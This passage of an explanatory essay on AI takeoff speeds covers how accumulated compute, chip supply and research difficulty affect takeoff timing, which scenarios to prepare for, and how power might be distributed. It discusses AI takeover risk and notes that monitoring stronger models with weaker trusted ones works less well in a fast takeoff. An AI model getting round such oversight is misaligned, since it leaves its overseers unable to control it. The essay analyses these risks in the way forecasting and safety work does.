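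A rough calculation supports Kokotajlo's suggestion that accumulated compute could make late takeoffs faster. If a company's compute grows 1.3-fold a year, it will have about eight times as much in 2035 as in 2027. In the earlier worked example, the slow case took 18 years on fixed compute. With eight times as many chips from the start, research would go eight times as fast, and it would take about 2.2 years. Larger training runs would shorten the takeoff further.

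His other reason is that the first AI able to do the research might use compute inefficiently. This is less convincing for a late start, because human researchers would have had eight more years to improve efficiency.

The AI Futures Project's model instead links early starts with fast takeoffs, partly because it assumes that coding and research taste improve together. Some of its settings also make automation more powerful both before and after AI takes over coding, so a simulation with favourable settings starts early and then moves quickly. In 17% of all simulations, better taste alone accelerates progress as strongly as in AI 2027. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%.

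These arguments are compatible. More chips make takeoff faster if the remaining research is equally hard, but a late start also suggests that AI research is harder than expected, which would slow takeoff. In the example above, the two effects would cancel if the remaining research took eight times as much work.

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, found signs of both effects. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The table shows how his estimates depend on the compute needed to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks, assuming 2020 algorithms.

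| Median training requirement | Takeoff under 1 year | Takeoff under 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ operations (his best guess) | 25% | 50% |
| 10³¹ operations | 40% | 70% |

AI that is easier to build therefore arrives sooner and has a faster takeoff. But when Davidson held that difficulty constant, a faster takeoff meant a later arrival. Shortening takeoff by two years delayed the final milestone by three years, because AI that could substantially speed up research also appeared later and had less time to help.

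Accumulated compute might also make takeoff start sooner. Davidson estimated that if companies still couldn't train human-level AI by about 2035, they would have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of their best models. Those copies might be able to automate AI research by working longer on each problem or trying many answers, even if one copy working normally couldn't. He thought this could bring human-level AI forward by about five years. Companies would then have less time to accumulate compute before takeoff.

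A late start also leaves companies less room to expand quickly. In Davidson's analysis, takeoffs of under a year depend heavily on companies rapidly moving a larger share of the world's chips into AI training, which they can't do if training already uses most of the chips. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* has a similar result. In that model, raising investment before takeoff makes takeoff significantly faster if investment would otherwise be below its maximum, but doesn't change its top speed if investment has already reached the maximum.

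Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) concludes that takeoffs that start later will probably be slower. One reason it gives is that software research is likely to be automated before chip design and production, so a late explosion is more likely to depend on the slower hardware loops. Nobody has measured how much of this effect accumulated compute would offset.

### Which scenario should people prepare for?

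The main argument for focusing on a fast takeoff is that it leaves the least time to respond. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that a takeoff of about a year would be too quick for a grassroots safety campaign or new legislation, so safety would depend on the leadership, safety researchers and other staff of a few companies. Openly available models wouldn't provide much of a check, since they would still be a year or two behind. He thinks that if companies published their arguments that each system is safe, the number of people checking their plans would rise from tens to hundreds.

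A fast takeoff would also make AI harder to control. Forethought points out that the most practical ways to prevent an AI takeover rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor and help train stronger ones. These methods work less well if each new model is far more capable than the last.

Recent evidence has made the fast scenario more urgent. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human researchers in 2027. They say that companies are not on track to align such a system, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

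Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that this focus draws attention away from slower routes to powerful AI. They expect AI to change the world mainly by doing ordinary jobs, and they expect progress to come more from expanding computing infrastructure than from automated AI research. They estimate that research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, while investment in equipment and other capital accounts for about half.

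Erdil and Barnett doubt that software could improve very far on a fixed stock of chips. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They calculate that if the elasticity between AI researchers and experiments were equally low, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Companies would then need more chips, and AI could speed up the supply only by spreading through the chip industry and probably much of the wider economy.

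People outside AI companies would notice this kind of takeoff. Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of automation to put many people out of work before AI causes explosive growth, so public opinion would change well before then. Governments would have more warning than in Alexander's scenario, and probably more public support for acting. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls their claim important if true, because so much attention goes to a software explosion followed by an industrial one.

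Erdil and Barnett's evidence is weaker for AI research than for research in general. They argue that AI won't be able to do a researcher's whole job until it can do most other jobs too, and their main example is medical science. They judge that only six of the 14 tasks they list for medical scientists can be done with abstract reasoning alone. But AI researchers do almost all of their work on computers. Erdil and Barnett also admit that they know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI can speed up AI research considerably before it takes over most other jobs.

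The best scenario to focus on may differ from person to person. Forethought compares cases where AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and considers how much good people could do in each:

| Kind of work | Scenarios where it probably does most good |
|---|---|
| Direct work on preventing AI takeover, by people who can start now | Those closer to 2027 |
| Funding work on preventing AI takeover | Those closer to 2035 |
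| Improving the future if there is no takeover | 2035 or later, perhaps closer to 2045 |

Funders have less to gain from the earliest scenario because organizations couldn't hire and train people fast enough to use much more money. Forethought also estimates that, if humans avoid a takeover, the future would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. These numbers are very rough, and Forethought admits that it might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

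The comparison also leaves out how likely each scenario is. Forethought published it in January 2026, ten months before Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts forward to 2027. Anyone who accepts the new forecasts should give the fast scenario more weight, whatever they think of the other estimates.

### Who would hold power?

The three feedback loops would also distribute power differently, according to Davidson and colleagues:

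| What drives the explosion | Who would have power over it | Countries most involved |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | The US |
| Software and chip design | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, with indirect influence for the chip industry | The US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip design and chip production | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, the chip industry, and much of mining, construction and energy | The US and its allies, China, the Gulf states and many others |

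A software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company. The company with the most chips and the best algorithms would improve its AI fastest, and if the explosion were large enough, its rivals might never catch up. New chips would arrive too slowly for the rivals to catch up by buying more. If progress depended on new chips, the leader would need the cooperation of suppliers in several countries. Fixed-compute forecasts leave out these suppliers, so readers who rely on these forecasts may underestimate how widely a slower takeoff would spread power.

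However, spreading power between countries doesn't necessarily spread it within them. Forethought's 2026 comparison includes estimates of the chance that fewer than twenty people end up controlling almost all of the world's resources, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. One of its two forecasters considered how likely the US or China was to gain a decisive lead over all rivals, and how likely a small group was to take control in that country. Multiplying these estimates gives:

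| AI research fully automated by | Small group rules through a US lead | Small group rules through a Chinese lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85% × 22% = 18.7% | 10% × 50% = 5% | 23.7% |
| 2035 | 55% × 10% = 5.5% | 30% × 50% = 15% | 20.5% |
| 2045 | 35% × 7% = 2.5% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 27.5% |

The forecaster's final estimates were close to these totals, at 24%, 20% and 25%. The other forecaster estimated 20%, 13.5% and 20%. Both thought the risk was lowest in the 2035 scenario. Later starts make a coup in the US less likely, partly because takeoff would be slower and institutions would have more time to prepare. But they also give China more time to catch up, and China may be able to expand chip production faster than the US.
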